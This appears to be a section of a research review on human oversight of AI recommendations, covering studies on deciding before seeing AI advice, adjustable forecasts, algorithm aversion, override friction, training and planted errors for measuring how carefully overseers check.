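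### Deciding before seeing the advice

In *To Trust or to Think*, Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021) tested three ways of making people think before they accept an AI's answer. They asked 199 people to reduce the carbohydrates in pictured meals by replacing an ingredient. One design had people choose before seeing the AI's suggestion, then let them change their choice. Another made them wait 30 seconds for the suggestion, and the third showed it only if they clicked a button.

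People followed fewer wrong suggestions with these designs than when the suggestion and an explanation appeared immediately, though they still followed some that they would have avoided on their own. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance most, so an employer who chose a design based on staff preferences would probably choose a less effective one. The designs also gave more help to people who enjoy mental effort.

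Vasconcelos and colleagues report that the same designs also reduced reliance on correct suggestions, so people may have come to rely less on the AI without getting much better at judging it. Deciding first could have this effect because people hold on to opinions they have already formed, as Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel's experiments suggest. Spitzer and colleagues cite research in which diagnostic suggestions helped physicians more when given before the physicians had formed a hypothesis.

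Deciding before seeing the AI's answer helps most when overseers are often right and the AI's mistakes are persuasive, and does the most harm when the AI is much more accurate than they are. An employment adviser could record her own category for a client before opening the algorithm's, which would also let her employer properly measure how much she relies on it. But a lawyer checking a language model's draft would have to write her own draft first, which would defeat the purpose of using the model.

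### Adjustable advice and other ways to reduce aversion

People are more willing to use an algorithm if they can change its output. In a 2018 follow-up to their work on algorithm aversion, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let some participants adjust a statistical model's forecasts, while others had to use the forecasts unchanged or not at all. Participants chose the model much more often when they could adjust it, even if only slightly. Those who could adjust it also forecast more accurately, because the model was better at forecasting than they were.

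A narrow limit on adjustments reduces the damage from bad ones but also prevents people from correcting a serious mistake. If the model predicts that a student will rank in the 60th percentile and the student actually ranks in the 30th, a person who can change the forecast by only 5 points still leaves an error of at least 25 points. Allowing small adjustments makes a good model easier to accept but gives little protection against a bad forecast. The vending-machine workers had a different kind of limit. They could override at most two quantities per machine, so they had to choose which recommendations to change.

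*Interaction Context is Key* (Capogrosso, Treffers and Welpe, 2025) combined 89 effect sizes from 32 experiments on reducing algorithm aversion. The average effect was 0.23, which means there was about a 56 per cent chance that someone who received an intervention was more favourable to the algorithm than someone who didn't. Interventions that changed the setting in which people used the algorithm had a larger effect of 0.55, which raises that chance to about 65 per cent.

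The measures that Capogrosso and colleagues consider most promising include telling people how many others found the algorithm useful and describing the task as more objective. These would help an overseer who rejects a good system out of prejudice, but they would raise trust in a bad system just as effectively, because they don't show which recommendations are right. Before using them, an employer should find out whether staff are wrong to resist the algorithm.

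Some offices make overriding an AI laborious, for example by requiring an explanation for each change. In *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 people checked an AI's readings of carbon emissions in company reports. Some only had to mark a reading as wrong, while others also had to supply the correct figure. Those who had to supply the figure accepted more wrong readings. A rule meant to make overseers careful about overriding an AI can therefore lead them to accept more of its mistakes.

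In the same experiment, people who had expressed scepticism about AI in a survey at least a week earlier found more errors and were more accurate. But among the tutors and other participants in Chen and colleagues' study, the more trusting group did better. Anyone could check an emissions figure against the table in front of them, so sceptics could act on their doubts. Praise was harder to judge, and doubts about it mostly led people to reject good verdicts.

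### Training and planted errors

Training could improve people's judgement if it taught them where a system fails and gave them practice in finding those failures. Most studies that involved training can't show whether it did, because they had no untrained group for comparison. In both *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* and the later trial with the traffic light, every physician had received training.

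In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and can't do, then diagnosed a case before and after consulting a chatbot. Among 185 students, diagnoses became more accurate after they used the chatbot. This doesn't show that the lecture helped, since the chatbot's advice could have produced the same improvement.

Feedback on individual answers has somewhat better support. In Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiment, feedback combined with a bonus helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Beck and colleagues found that bonuses alone had no consistent effect. Overseers in employment offices and courts may wait months or years for feedback that people solving puzzles can get immediately.

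Planted errors offer faster feedback. An employer inserts recommendations it knows to be wrong, records whether overseers catch them, and then tells them which were wrong. This also provides enough known errors to measure how often overseers catch them. If an AI is wrong 1 per cent of the time and an overseer sees 500 recommendations a month, she meets only about five real errors, and nobody may know which they are. If her employer plants 20 more each month and she catches 45 of the 60 planted in three months, her true catch rate for such errors is probably between 63 and 84 per cent.

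Those 20 errors would also raise the share of wrong recommendations from 1 per cent to nearly 5, giving her more reason to check. But she might start rejecting sound advice. To detect that, the employer would have to count how often she rejects recommendations it knows are right, including some that look surprising. The planted errors would need to resemble the AI's real mistakes, and someone would have to remove any she missed before they affected a client.

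The evidence mainly supports using planted errors to measure how carefully overseers check, rather than to make them check more carefully. Anthropic's test, which put a dangerous command in each coding session, revealed how few testers were reading the requests, but it was not designed to show whether repeated tests would make people read more carefully. Beck and colleagues came closer to testing an effect on behaviour by making the first three readings either all right or all wrong, but their main findings do not include an improvement from seeing early errors. Vicente and Matute cite studies in which people who saw an AI fail at the start followed its advice less afterwards, but they warn that a bad first impression can also make people too reluctant to use it. An employer who tries planted errors should therefore introduce them for only some overseers and compare how the two groups handle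 both correct and incorrect advice.
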